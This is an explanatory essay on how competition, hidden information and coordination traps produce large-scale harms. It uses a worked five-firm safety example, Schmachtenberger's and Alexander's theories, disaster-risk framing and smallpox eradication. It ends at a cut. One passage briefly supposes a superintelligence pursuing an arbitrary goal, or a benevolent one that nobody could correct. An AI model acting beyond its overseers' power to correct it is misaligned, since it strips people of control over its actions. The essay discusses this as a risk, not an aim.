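# How competition, unequal information and failed coordination cause large-scale harm, and whether governance should target these causes or their results

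## How reasonable choices can add up to a disaster

Some large-scale harms happen although almost nobody involved wants them. Fishing fleets empty the waters they depend on, and rival states build arsenals that leave all of them less secure. Economists and political scientists trace many such cases to underlying processes, meaning standing patterns of incentives or information that can produce many different harms. Three of them come up again and again. Competition sets firms, states or laboratories against each other for customers, territory or priority, so that a cost which one of them accepts becomes an advantage for the rest. Information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that another does not. A coordination trap is a situation that all participants would like to leave but that none gains by leaving alone. (Some writers say "multipolar trap" or, after an essay by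 the blogger Scott Alexander, "Moloch".)

People who want to prevent such harms disagree about where to intervene. A government can try to change the process that causes them, restrict dangerous things one at a time, or make someone pay after the damage is done. An invented example with small numbers can show how these processes work and why the choice between the approaches is not obvious.

### Five firms and one precaution

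Five chemical firms share an industrial site. If none of them takes precautions, there is a 5% chance each year of a fire that spreads across the whole site and costs every firm 100. Any firm can pay 2 a year for a night watch on its storage tanks. Each watch lowers the chance of the fire by one percentage point, so five watches bring it to zero.

Hiring a watch costs a firm 2 and removes a 1% chance of losing 100, which is worth 1. Each manager correctly calculates that hiring one would leave the firm 1 worse off, however many of the other firms do so. All five therefore skip it, and each firm expects to lose 5 a year. If all five had hired a watch, each would have paid 2 and run no risk.

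That sum leaves out most of the benefit, though. One watch saves the five firms a total of 5, and 4 of that goes to firms that did not pay for it. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) retells. Each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both keep silent. Mutual confession is an equilibrium, meaning that neither prisoner can gain by changing only their own choice. For the five firms, the only equilibrium is "everybody skips".

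Three of the firms could make a deal among themselves to keep watch. With three watches the risk falls to 2%, so each member of the group bears 4 (the watch plus the remaining risk) instead of 5. But the two outsiders bear only 2, and any member who drops out goes from 4 to 3, so the deal needs something to keep members from leaving. It also tends to stop growing. Once the three are firmly committed, the other two gain nothing even from a pact between themselves, because each would swap a risk worth 2 for a watch costing 2. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, showed more generally that a group that restrains itself can be large enough to leave the remaining players with no reason to join, unless it threatens to disband.

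### When all five must act

Suppose instead that the fire can start at any unwatched tank and that one unwatched tank creates the same 5% risk as five, so the risk disappears only if all five firms hire a watch. The table shows one firm's expected yearly loss under the old and new assumptions.

| Other firms with a watch | Prisoner's dilemma: skip | Prisoner's dilemma: hire | Stag hunt: skip | Stag hunt: hire |
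|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The last row is the important one. In the stag hunt, a firm that expects all four others to hire a watch should hire one too, since 2 is less than 5. There are two equilibria, one in which every firm hires and one in which none does, and all five firms prefer the first. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can abandon the other and catch a hare alone. Brian Skyrms, who did much to revive interest in the game, writes in *The Stag Hunt* about the tension between risk and mutual benefit, and about trust.

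Hiring a watch leaves a firm 3 better off if the other four all hire one too (it loses 2 instead of 5) and 2 worse off if any of them does not, so a firm should hire if it thinks the chance that all four will do so is above 40%. If it thinks their choices are independent, it needs to be about 80% sure of each one. With twenty firms on the site, it would need to be about 95% sure of each of the other nineteen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that a single polluter would spoil. If there are many residents and each is as likely to pollute as not, only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate.

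Both games are coordination traps that can leave the firms with the same bad outcome, an expected loss of 5 each, but the ways out differ. In the stag hunt, reassurance may be enough. If an inspector reports that the other four watches are on duty, the fifth firm has sufficient reason to keep its own watch, and afterwards no firm wants to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report doesn't help, because a firm that is certain of the other four still saves 1 by skipping. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than 1 for skipping or a contract that a court will enforce. Schelling treats this as the major division among such problems, between improvements that enforce themselves once people expect them and improvements that need coercion, contract or central decision. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, had already named the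 two problems the isolation paradox and the assurance problem.

It can be hard in practice to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Schelling's paper opens with ice hockey in 1969, when hardly any professional wore a helmet, even after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he went without "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear them. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but did not follow through. The magazine gave several reasons for the players' reluctance, and they fit different games. Some players thought a helmet made them less effective. If they were right, a player without a helmet has an advantage even when all the others wear one, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Others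 feared ridicule, which would stop once everyone wore a helmet, and that is closer to a stag hunt. A campaign of mutual promises might end the ridicule, but it would not remove the advantage of playing without a helmet. A league rule works in either case, which is a point in favour of rules when nobody is sure which game the players are in.

Some writers think that real prisoner's dilemmas are rarer than they look. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* suggests checking whether a seeming dilemma repeats, and whether reputation or contracts could reward good behaviour. Repetition makes a large difference to the five firms. Suppose each firm hires a watch every year until any firm skips, and then never hires one again. A firm that skips saves 1 that year but loses 5 instead of 2 in every later year, so skipping pays only if the firm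 values next year at less than a quarter of this one. John Nash noticed in the early 1950s that such permanent retaliation is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. It is also an equilibrium for nobody ever to hire, so the repeated dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt.

The threat of retaliation is a real objection to gloomy readings of the prisoner's dilemma, but it carries less weight for catastrophes than for everyday business. Firms can retaliate only if they are still dealing with each other the next year, and a big enough fire ends those dealings. They also need to be able to see who failed to cooperate.

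### What customers and rivals cannot see

Now suppose customers would pay a firm 1.5 more a year if they could see that it keeps a night watch, perhaps because they want a supplier that will still exist in spring. Under the original assumption that each watch lowers the risk by one percentage point, a visible watch brings the firm 2.5 (1 from lower risk and 1.5 from customers) and costs 2. All five firms therefore hire one, and the danger disappears without any agreement or rule.

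If customers cannot see whether a firm has a watch, a firm without one can claim that it does. Customers who understand this pay no firm extra. The watch is again worth 1 to a firm and costs 2, so no firm hires one. Customers would have paid extra for a watch and firms would have accepted, but there is no way to enforce the deal.

Economists divide problems of unequal information into hidden quality and hidden action. Hidden quality concerns the condition of a thing before a deal is made, such as whether the steel in a tank is sound or whether a used car is one of the "lemons" in George Akerlof's 1970 paper. Hidden action concerns what someone does, typically after the deal, such as whether a night watchman walks his round. A test before purchase can reveal hidden quality, but hidden action calls for continued monitoring.

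It also matters whether a firm can prove that it is honest. Schelling distinguishes choices that people can reveal, such as getting a vaccination that leaves a scar, from choices that are "not only invisible but unrevealable", such as not fouling a public pond. In the example, a firm gains 0.5 from keeping a watch that customers can see, so it would pay an auditor up to 0.5 for a certificate they trust. If honest auditing costs more than that, or if no auditor could tell whether the firm keeps watch, the firm's good intentions will not bring in customers' money.

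Competition gives each firm more reason to skip the watch. Suppose a night watch slows deliveries, so that a firm with one loses 1 in orders to four rivals without one, and a firm that drops its watch while the rest keep theirs wins 1 in orders from them. The watch now effectively costs 3. Even when customers can see it and pay for it, it brings in only 2.5, and the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma. But the orders one firm loses go to the others, so if all five hire a watch, no orders move, and each firm pays 2, collects 1.5 from its customers and runs no risk. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, therefore costs each firm less than taking the same precaution alone.

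Competition turns into a race when arriving first brings a large prize and precautions slow competitors down. John Platt's *Social Traps* (1973) uses a party game invented by the economist Martin Shubik to illustrate how rivals can escalate. Someone auctions a dollar, and the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder gets the dollar. A bidder who has offered 95 cents and been outbid at a dollar can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and, if that wins, lose only 5 cents. The other bidder then faces the same choice. In one trial with play money, the price of the dollar reached $4.

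The processes also reinforce each other. When rivals cannot see one another's precautions, it is hard for them to reach the 80% confidence in each other that they need in a five-firm stag hunt. Hidden action can therefore keep them in the bad equilibrium even though they would all prefer the better one. Secrecy can itself be a coordination failure. All five firms might learn from pooled reports of near-misses, but none wants to publish first because a firm that does so while its four competitors keep quiet may well look like the most dangerous of the five.

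### Where the ideas come from

The modern literature begins with Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Social scientists had generally assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not do so without coercion or a separate individual reward, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the structure of this argument as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons", in which each herder on an open pasture keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Schelling worked out in 1973 how many different games can underlie such stories. In the same year Platt compared these situations to a fish trap,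 which is easy to enter and hard to back out of, and wrote that many troublesome social problems persist because of this structure and "not by stupidity or avarice or immorality".

Critics soon found the early versions too bleak. Platt himself thought Hardin had made his cattle owners much more stupid than real ones. He pointed to fishermen and hunters, who often support the commissions that sell them licences and limit their catch. Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that managed shared resources themselves without collapse, and she received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work (Wikipedia, *Tragedy of the commons*).

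Researchers also disagree about the effect of group size. Olson expected small groups to do better, and the example supports this if the total benefit stays fixed. With fifty firms, each removing a tenth of a percentage point, a watch is worth 0.1 to the firm that pays for it. The sociologist Pamela Oliver replied that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute. Platt suspected that a common authority may even be easier to set up among many competitors than among two or three, because the rest can more easily deal with one strong member's demands for special treatment.

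### Causes, dangers and damage

Not every disaster has this structure. An arsonist who wants the site to burn is not in a trap, and fines that would change a cost-conscious manager's decision may not deter him. If nobody knows that the solvent in the tanks can ignite, nobody has information that others lack, so the remedy is research. (Platt uses "trap" more broadly and counts a man who shoots a friend because he "didn't know it was loaded" as a victim of one.) Lightning and earthquakes are not traps either, although deciding who pays for the lightning rods can easily become one.

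An externality can also do harm without any trap among the people who cause it. If the price of a night watch rises to 6, the five firms would turn it down even if they decided together, because it saves them only 5 between them. But if the fire would also do 1,000 of damage in a neighbouring town, each watch saves the town 10, and the town has no say in the decision. Better coordination among the firms would not help the residents. It may even hurt them, since firms that can agree on precautions can also agree on prices or on keeping quiet. Schelling warns that the people solving their collective problem may be racketeers or would-be monopolists.

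The visible result of an underlying process can mean either a specific danger, such as the solvent in the tanks, a pathogen, a weapon or an AI system, or damage already done, such as the burnt-out site. Rules can target the danger, the damage or the process itself. A ban on the solvent removes that danger quickly and can be enforced without measuring the firms' incentives. But the incentives remain, and if the firms switch to another flammable liquid they will again skip the night watch. A rule that every firm must keep a watch, or a certificate that customers trust, changes what is profitable for the firms whatever is in the tanks, but only if somebody can check that they keep the watch.

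Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, but it can also change the decisions that lead to the harm. A firm that skips its watch leaves the other four with a combined expected loss of 4. If it knows it will have to compensate them, its expected cost of skipping is 5, while the watch costs 2, so it hires the watch. This works only if a court can establish after the fire which firm had nobody on duty, and that firm still has the money to pay.

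## The view that most catastrophic risks share a few causes

Some writers think nuclear arsenals, engineered pathogens and climate change all result from a few underlying processes. They expect a government that deals with one such danger to face another soon afterwards because those processes continue, just as the five firms' incentives stayed the same after their solvent was banned.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent writer and speaker on the future of civilisation, holds the boldest version of this view. "All (human induced) existential and catastrophic risks are symptoms of two underlying generator functions," he writes in Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society.) He uses "generator function" to mean an underlying cause of many dangers. One is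 win-lose competition combined with fast-growing technology, and the other is the building of complicated systems that wear away the natural systems they depend on.

### Win-lose games and fragile systems

A win-lose or "rivalrous" game, in Schmachtenberger's sense, is any contest in which a person, company or country can gain by harming outsiders or something everybody shares. He told the podcast Future Thinkers that competitors harm each other directly because one side's win is the other side's loss. They also harm shared resources when they pollute, extract too much or spread false information to protect a secret. People have done this since the first civilisations, but less powerful tools used to limit the damage they could do.

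Lions and gazelles compete too, but lions don't wipe out the gazelles. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Schmachtenberger attributes this to mutations occurring at a similar rate in both species, so that gazelles get faster about as quickly as lions do. He adds that even the most formidable lion is only one and a half or two times as powerful as the median one. Humans can invent new tools without waiting for mutations. A lion that suddenly became a thousand times faster would eat every gazelle and then starve, and he thinks a trawler with a mile-long net has a similar advantage over fish.

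An inventor does not stay ahead for long, because rivals see the new weapon or fishing method, copy it and improve on it. Each round leaves all of them more powerful. If the harm they do grows with their power, it must eventually exceed what a planet of fixed size can absorb. Since he also believes nobody can halt technology, he concludes that the win-lose games have to end.

The claim that more power leads to more harm needs support, because technology also helps people prevent and repair damage. Schmachtenberger replies that breaking things is easier than building them. He told Rutt that this is a separate generator function, so he gives three in the interview and two on his website. He also argues that inventing something takes far less work than finding out all its long-term effects. The plough relieved local famines but contributed to deserts, and the combustion engine rid cities of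 horse manure but brought oil spills and climate change. These are fair examples of unforeseen side effects, but they don't establish that the side effects usually outweigh the benefits, which the argument also requires.

Schmachtenberger argues that people make systems more fragile by replacing things that repair themselves, such as forests that grow back after a fire, with things that don't, such as houses. They also take materials out of living systems and leave waste behind faster than those systems can cope. He thinks earlier civilisations failed in a related way. When Rome fell, other societies carried on, but today a single network of supply chains connects nearly everybody. This part of his theory doesn't depend on rivalry, since a world government with no competitors could still exhaust its soil.

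### What competitors give up to win

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) reaches a similar diagnosis with less theory and more examples. Moloch is the god of child sacrifice, whom Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" made a symbol of everything inhuman in modern society. Alexander uses the name for situations in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest lose out. Soon everyone left has made it, so nobody has an edge and the thing they valued is gone.

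One of his examples is an island where rats live comfortably and spend their spare time on art. Once the population has grown to the limit of the food supply, rats that give up art to look for food survive slightly more often, and after enough generations no rat makes art, though no rat wanted this. *Moloch*, an entry by Ruby and Ravid in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, gives the milder example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications and end up with the same money as before.

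If competition always worked like this, the world would be much worse than it is. Alexander names four things that limit it: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He imagines coffee plantations in Ethiopia that compete for American buyers. They can't let the coffee get too bad or the wages too low, because customers or workers would leave. But if they discover a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill, a plantation that refuses to use it only loses business as long as customers don't know about the harm.

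Alexander fears that technology will weaken all four restraints. Machines that need no sleep remove a physical limit on how hard an owner can drive a workforce. If people could copy digital minds at will, the copies would use up any spare resources. A firm that has automated its work no longer needs to keep workers happy, and people who can trade untraceably are harder to hold to an agreement. He sees two ways for this to end badly. A superintelligent AI might pursue some arbitrary goal at the expense of everything else, or emulated human minds might compete until they had edited out everything that makes life worth living. His way out is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition for good. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for global governance starts from a related worry.)

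Alexander wants somebody benevolent to win, which is nearly the opposite of Schmachtenberger's remedy of leaving nobody in a position to win. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger gives a reason to distrust even a benevolent dictator, who must keep immediate subordinates content or be overthrown by them, and so ends up serving them first. Alexander's superintelligence would presumably not need such supporters, but then nobody could correct it if its values were slightly wrong.

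Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay seems to assume completely selfish competitors, and that niceness has a good chance if they are only 95% selfish. A little kindness does help in some games, but how much is enough depends on the payoffs. In the five-firm prisoner's dilemma, a watch costs a firm 2, saves it 1 and saves the other firms a total of 4. A manager will hire one if they give the other firms' losses more than a quarter of the weight they give their own firm's. At a weight of 5%, the watch is worth only 1.2 to the manager, who still won't hire one. Fierce competition also means that competitors lose more by being kind.

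Much of what Alexander describes is wasteful rather than catastrophic. Unpopular subsidies and overpriced universities, for example, can last for decades without killing anyone. His account bears on catastrophic risk when competitors give up caution. It is useful because it implies that competition should be most dangerous when customers can't see the harm, when the victims are neither customers nor workers, or when no one can enforce an agreement.

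### Fifty dangers in a century

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that preventing one scenario, such as a third world war or an AI disaster, gains little time because another will come along. He gave no figures, but a hypothetical example shows why the argument has force. Suppose new technologies bring 50 dangers over a century, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acts, and specialists cut each chance to 1%. The chance of avoiding all 50 catastrophes is then 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one.

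| Number of dangers | Chance of catastrophe from each | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 92% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 25 | 1% | 22% |
| 12 | 1% | 11% |

The specialists' work has greatly reduced the total risk, which would be 92% without it. But they would have to cut the risk from each danger by another factor of ten to bring the total down to 5%. The next century would also bring fifty more dangers, and at 1% each, the total over two centuries would be 63%. If the underlying process changed so that only 25 dangers arrived, the total for one century would drop to 22% without any improvement in the specialists' work, and it would stay lower in the following century if the change lasted.

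How alarming this is depends heavily on the assumptions. Nobody knows whether to expect fifty dangers or twelve, and the calculation assumes that they keep arriving and that people never get better at dealing with them. If regulators learned from experience, so that each new danger was 10% less likely than the last to end in catastrophe, the total chance would stay below 10% however many arrived. A continuing series of dangers makes catastrophe nearly certain in the long run only if the chance from each new one doesn't shrink fast enough.

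Assuming that the dangers are independent is hard to reconcile with the claim that they share a cause, because a shared cause should tend to make them all more likely or all less likely. Suppose there are fifty dangers and an even chance that the century has good or bad institutions. Each danger has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe under good institutions and a 1.9% chance under bad ones. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 33%, compared with 39% if the dangers were independent. The shared cause therefore makes the overall estimate slightly lower. It also becomes a much better target for governance, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 62% with bad institutions and 5% with good ones.

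Finally, targeting a cause helps only if somebody can change it. If years of diplomacy reduced the number of dangers only from 50 to 45, the total risk would fall from 39% to 36%. If the same effort spent on the individual dangers cut each from 1% to 0.5%, the total risk would fall to 22%. The argument from recurrence is a reason to look for changes to the process, but it can't show that any are worth making.

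### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Academic researchers also criticise studying one danger at a time, though most of them don't focus on competition. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the best-known books on existential risk for going through a short list of dangers (engineered pandemics, advanced AI, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids) and asking whether each could kill everyone. They think this approach favours speculative dangers, for which an author can tell a complete story, and neglects the political and economic conditions behind all the dangers.

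One alternative they cite is a 2018 proposal by Liu, Lauta and Maas to examine catastrophic risk in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The terms come from disaster research. *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a 2023 briefing by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people and things in places the hazard can reach. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make them more susceptible to the hazard. In the chemical site example, the solvent is a hazard, the houses next door are exposed, and a town without a fire brigade is vulnerable.

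Analysts often write risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. This is only a rough guide, but it explains why someone might look beyond the hazard for causes other than competition. A volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more has about a one in six chance of happening in any century, according to Stauffer and colleagues. It could block enough sunlight to deprive between 1 and 2.9 billion people of food. Competition doesn't cause such eruptions and nobody can prevent them, but governments can decide how much food to store. As of 2023, there was no global fund specifically for such preparations.

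Cremer and Kemp would add response as a further element, because measures against a risk can create new ones. For example, some scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying might do little direct damage while it continued, but if a war or another calamity stopped it for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive all at once. A list of hazards would probably omit this catastrophe, because it comes from the combination of the spraying and the calamity that stops it.

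In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal and held up billions of dollars in trade. Close connections between economies make small shocks easier to bear, because one region's surplus can cover another's shortage, but they also let a large failure spread. On this systemic view, the structure of the world economy both creates hazards and magnifies them. Companies run without spare stock or a second supplier partly because of competition, but also because of convenience and the gains from specialisation, which would remain even if the companies stopped competing.

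Stauffer and colleagues took a more empirical approach. They asked experts which of the 302 hazards in the UN office's existing catalogue could escalate into a global catastrophe, a term that usually means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. All 26 experts who gave a view on war between states thought it could. Experts split 38 to 39 on flash floods. The ten hazards with the most agreement include pandemics, nuclear winter, resistance to antibiotics and other antimicrobials, and, more surprisingly, harmful algal blooms. Respondents also named climate change and AI, which the catalogue lacked.

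The survey drew on 254 responses, so only about a tenth of the respondents expressed a view on war, and agreement among experts doesn't measure probability. Still, the result supports the idea that a small minority of hazards deserves special attention. The briefing then lists features these hazards share, such as exponential growth, effects that cascade from one sector to another and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. These are similarities in how disasters unfold. A virus and a computer worm can both spread exponentially even though their causes are entirely different. Shared features justify shared defences, such as finding where someone can interrupt a cascade, but they aren't evidence for a shared cause.

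Cremer and Kemp go further and doubt that competition decides which technologies people build. They use historical examples to challenge the theory that military and economic rivalry works like natural selection, so that somebody will almost certainly build anything that gives a strong strategic advantage. People used glass and steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to cut enemy supply lines, and a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further work. This is a real case of restraint, but it doesn't show that states would give up a decisive weapon.

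Responsibility may also be more concentrated than talk of global processes suggests. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead in AI. People who want to reduce the risks could put pressure on these states and companies without first reforming competition in general. Schmachtenberger would reply that the incentive would remain and someone else would respond to it. That is plausible for a profitable product, but less so for a weapons programme that only a few governments can afford.

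### How strong a claim the arguments support

Schmachtenberger's theory is easiest to attack for claiming that all catastrophic risks share the same few causes. Deliberate mass murder and unforeseeable accidents both seem to be exceptions. He could answer that a lone attacker relies on tools developed by rival companies and armies, and that such accidents are side effects of complicated systems. But that would explain why the attacker's tools existed, not why somebody used them, and a more cooperative world would still need to secure its laboratories. Only by studying case histories can we determine how often competition was the deciding factor.

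The causes are also so broad that rivalry or fragility could probably explain almost any catastrophe after the event. If any contest in which somebody could gain at another's expense counts as a win-lose game, nearly every human activity involves one, including the activities that prevent disasters. Schmachtenberger told Rutt in their interview that he could prove his set of causes complete, but he did not give the proof, saying it would take longer than they had.

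The theory becomes testable if its defenders accept narrower predictions. One is that precautions weaken when competition in an industry intensifies. Another is that if a government bans one dangerous product but leaves the incentives alone, companies will bring out substitutes with similar dangers. A third is that if a common rule makes carelessness less profitable for all competitors, dangers that nobody had listed will also become rarer. None of these predictions requires every catastrophe to have the same cause.

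Rutt pressed Schmachtenberger on whether ordinary reform might be enough. Rutt suggested that governments could limit the influence of money on politics and make companies pay for the harm they cause to others. For example, a carbon tax could start at $50 a ton and rise by $10 a year to $200, with a matching tariff on imports from countries that refuse to adopt one. Schmachtenberger thinks this cannot work even in principle, because politicians and officials have their own careers to protect, and companies that stand to lose from a law will fund its opponents or move abroad. In his view, governments also face coordination traps with each other. If the United States taxed Chinese goods and Brazil kept buying them, American voters would see others getting ahead and want the tax repealed.

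These serious difficulties can make reform fail, but they don't make failure inevitable. A tariff can change what most exporters find profitable without every country's support. If self-interested officials and foreign rivals made every reform fail, they would also threaten Schmachtenberger's alternative.

That alternative consists of "anti-rivalrous" arrangements, in which one person's gain directly benefits others. In his examples, if you own the only car, I can't use it. If a supermarket has enough trolleys for its busiest hour, your using one doesn't stop me from using another. If everybody has access to a music studio, your access lets me hear better music. He would extend the principle to transport, where he thinks shared vehicles could meet the same need with about a twentieth of today's number. He doesn't see how the system could work with private property. A small group would start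 it, and others would join when they saw how well its members lived.

Nobody has yet worked this out in detail. Schmachtenberger says on *The Jim Rutt Show* that no adequate design exists, and Rutt, who took part in an earlier attempt to plan such a society, says his group found no reasonable way to get there. Schmachtenberger also believes that warlike societies slaughtered peaceful ones in the past, which suggests the new society could be attacked too. He expects it to avoid this by giving useful inventions to its neighbours and teaching them its methods. That may work, but only if powerful outsiders would rather accept this help than conquer the society.

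Defenders of the view can fairly reply that a cause can be identified before anyone knows how to change it, just as a doctor can identify a disease that has no cure. But knowing such a cause is of limited use to a government deciding what to do next year. Common rules, inspections and liability are much less ambitious than ending rivalry, and they can already change some of the incentives that competitors face.

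The weaker claim that a few underlying processes contribute to many man-made dangers still holds. Where they do, addressing only the dangers leaves people with reasons to create more. Suppose competition lies behind 30 of the 50 dangers in the earlier example, and common rules prevent half of those 30. The chance of at least one catastrophe then falls from 39% to about 30%. Specialists who halved the chance of catastrophe from each of the 50 dangers would reduce the overall chance further, to 22%. Doing both would reduce it to about 16%.

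## The view that specific dangers should be tackled one by one

Many people who work on a single danger would accept that competition or secrecy helps to cause it, but they doubt that anyone knows how to change these causes in time, whereas people know a fair amount about stopping a virus. A government can estimate the cost of a specific target, give one agency the job and check every year whether the danger has shrunk. It is hard to do any of this for a goal like "less rivalry", which has no unit of measurement and no obvious agency to pursue it.

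A danger must also get through several steps before it kills many people, and blocking one of them is enough to stop it. Terrorists who want to cause a pandemic must get hold of a pathogen and release it where it can spread, and it must then spread faster than doctors can contain it. A laboratory that locks its freezers can stop them at the first step without knowing their motives.

Reforming competition may also take longer than the danger allows. Suppose a danger has a hazard rate of 1% a year, meaning a 1% chance each year that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Reformers need 30 years to remove the cause, after which the danger disappears. Specialists need only three years, but they can do no more than halve the hazard rate. Over the first 50 years the chance of disaster is 26% with the reform alone and 23% with the specialists alone, and the reform pulls ahead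 only after about 57 years. (It might of course remove other dangers along the way, which is the recurrence argument again.)

### The eradication of smallpox

The best-known success against a single danger is the campaign against smallpox. Donald Henderson, who directed it for the World Health Organization (WHO), estimated that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century (cited in Our World in Data). The century's wars killed fewer than half as many, according to *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010).

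The WHO's director general first proposed a global campaign in 1953, but the attempt failed. According to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, the United States thought it too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had walked out of the organisation. In May 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, came to the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis and called for a campaign. Manela connects the visit to Nikita Khrushchev's new policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West.

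The World Health Assembly agreed in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but the disease was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year when the WHO began an intensified programme in January 1967, aiming to finish in ten years. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, less than a year after the deadline. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, after two more years of searching for cases.

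If a fifth of the people infected in 1967 died, smallpox was killing 2 to 3 million people a year. At that rate, eradication has averted very roughly 20 to 30 million deaths per decade. That estimate could be too high, because countries would have gone on vaccinating anyway, or too low, because the world's population has more than doubled since 1967.

The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. International donors provided $98 million in total, and the countries where smallpox was endemic provided $200 million. Because the United States no longer has to vaccinate against the disease or treat it, it saves the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days.

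The superpowers probably contributed less to smallpox eradication than a summary on the history site Bunk suggests, which attributes much of the funding to the United States and most of the vaccine to the Soviet Union. The endemic countries paid about two thirds of the cost, and a participant's account in Healio (2013) puts the initial need at 300 million doses a year, of which the two superpowers promised 75 million. When laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine from all the producing countries, less than 10% was good enough. The producers agreed on a manual, and consultants visited laboratories that needed help. Within five years every batch met international standards and developing countries were making more than 80% of the vaccine. Progress towards a less competitive world would be hard to test in this way.

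The two superpowers remained rivals throughout. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Cold War as first an obstacle to their collaboration and later a major reason for it, since both countries wanted to show their strengths and put détente into practice. They cooperated even though the Soviet Union, as Slair recounts, was also developing a lethal strain of smallpox as a weapon.

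It is less clear how far the example generalises. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the smallpox campaign had succeeded. Smallpox was an unusually good target because it spread slowly and one vaccination gave protection. Neither superpower had to give up an advantage to fight it. The United States would have recovered its money within nine months even if it had paid ten times as much, so it was hardly in a prisoner's dilemma. Countries where smallpox was endemic were in something closer to a stag hunt, because any country that failed could reinfect its neighbours. Smallpox is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate against a danger that neither profits from, but much weaker evidence that they can cooperate over a technology that each wants to have first.

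### Broad and targeted efforts

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) compares two ways of making the distant future better. Targeted efforts aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad efforts, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. The two lie on a spectrum, and changing how states or companies compete belongs towards the broad end.

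*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, on the EA Forum, quotes Beckstead's argument for broad work. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel with a telephone in it and wants people in the future to have telephones. He argues that drafting telephone designs would be a waste of time, and that becoming a teacher or defending science against its political and religious enemies would help more, because later generations would be far better placed to work out the details.

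Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), replies that the comparison with earlier centuries is misleading. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, so specialists can now study the actual danger. He adds that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted ones. This imbalance is a good reason to give the next dollar to targeted work, but it doesn't settle the dispute about underlying processes, because most of the broad spending presumably goes to things like schools and very little to helping rivals reach agreements they can trust.

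In 2013 Beckstead thought nobody knew where the best opportunities lay on the spectrum from broad to targeted work. By his interview with Wiblin (2017), *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, he had moved towards the targeted end. He had been waiting for better-informed people to produce a secret argument that AI mattered less than it seemed, and largely hadn't heard one. He had also noticed how many people already want broad improvements such as faster economic growth. Wiblin added that growth gives more power to people who do harm as well as people who do good. Both men made an exception for better values and forecasting, which are harder to misuse.

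Beckstead told Wiblin that the choice between targeted and broad work depends partly on how much of the future people can anticipate. Those who think some dangers are predictable enough to prepare for should lean towards targeted work, and those who expect mostly surprises should lean towards broad work. By this test a government could reasonably do both, with specialists for the pathogens it knows about and general reforms for dangers thirty years away that it can't predict.

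### Great-power war as a risk factor

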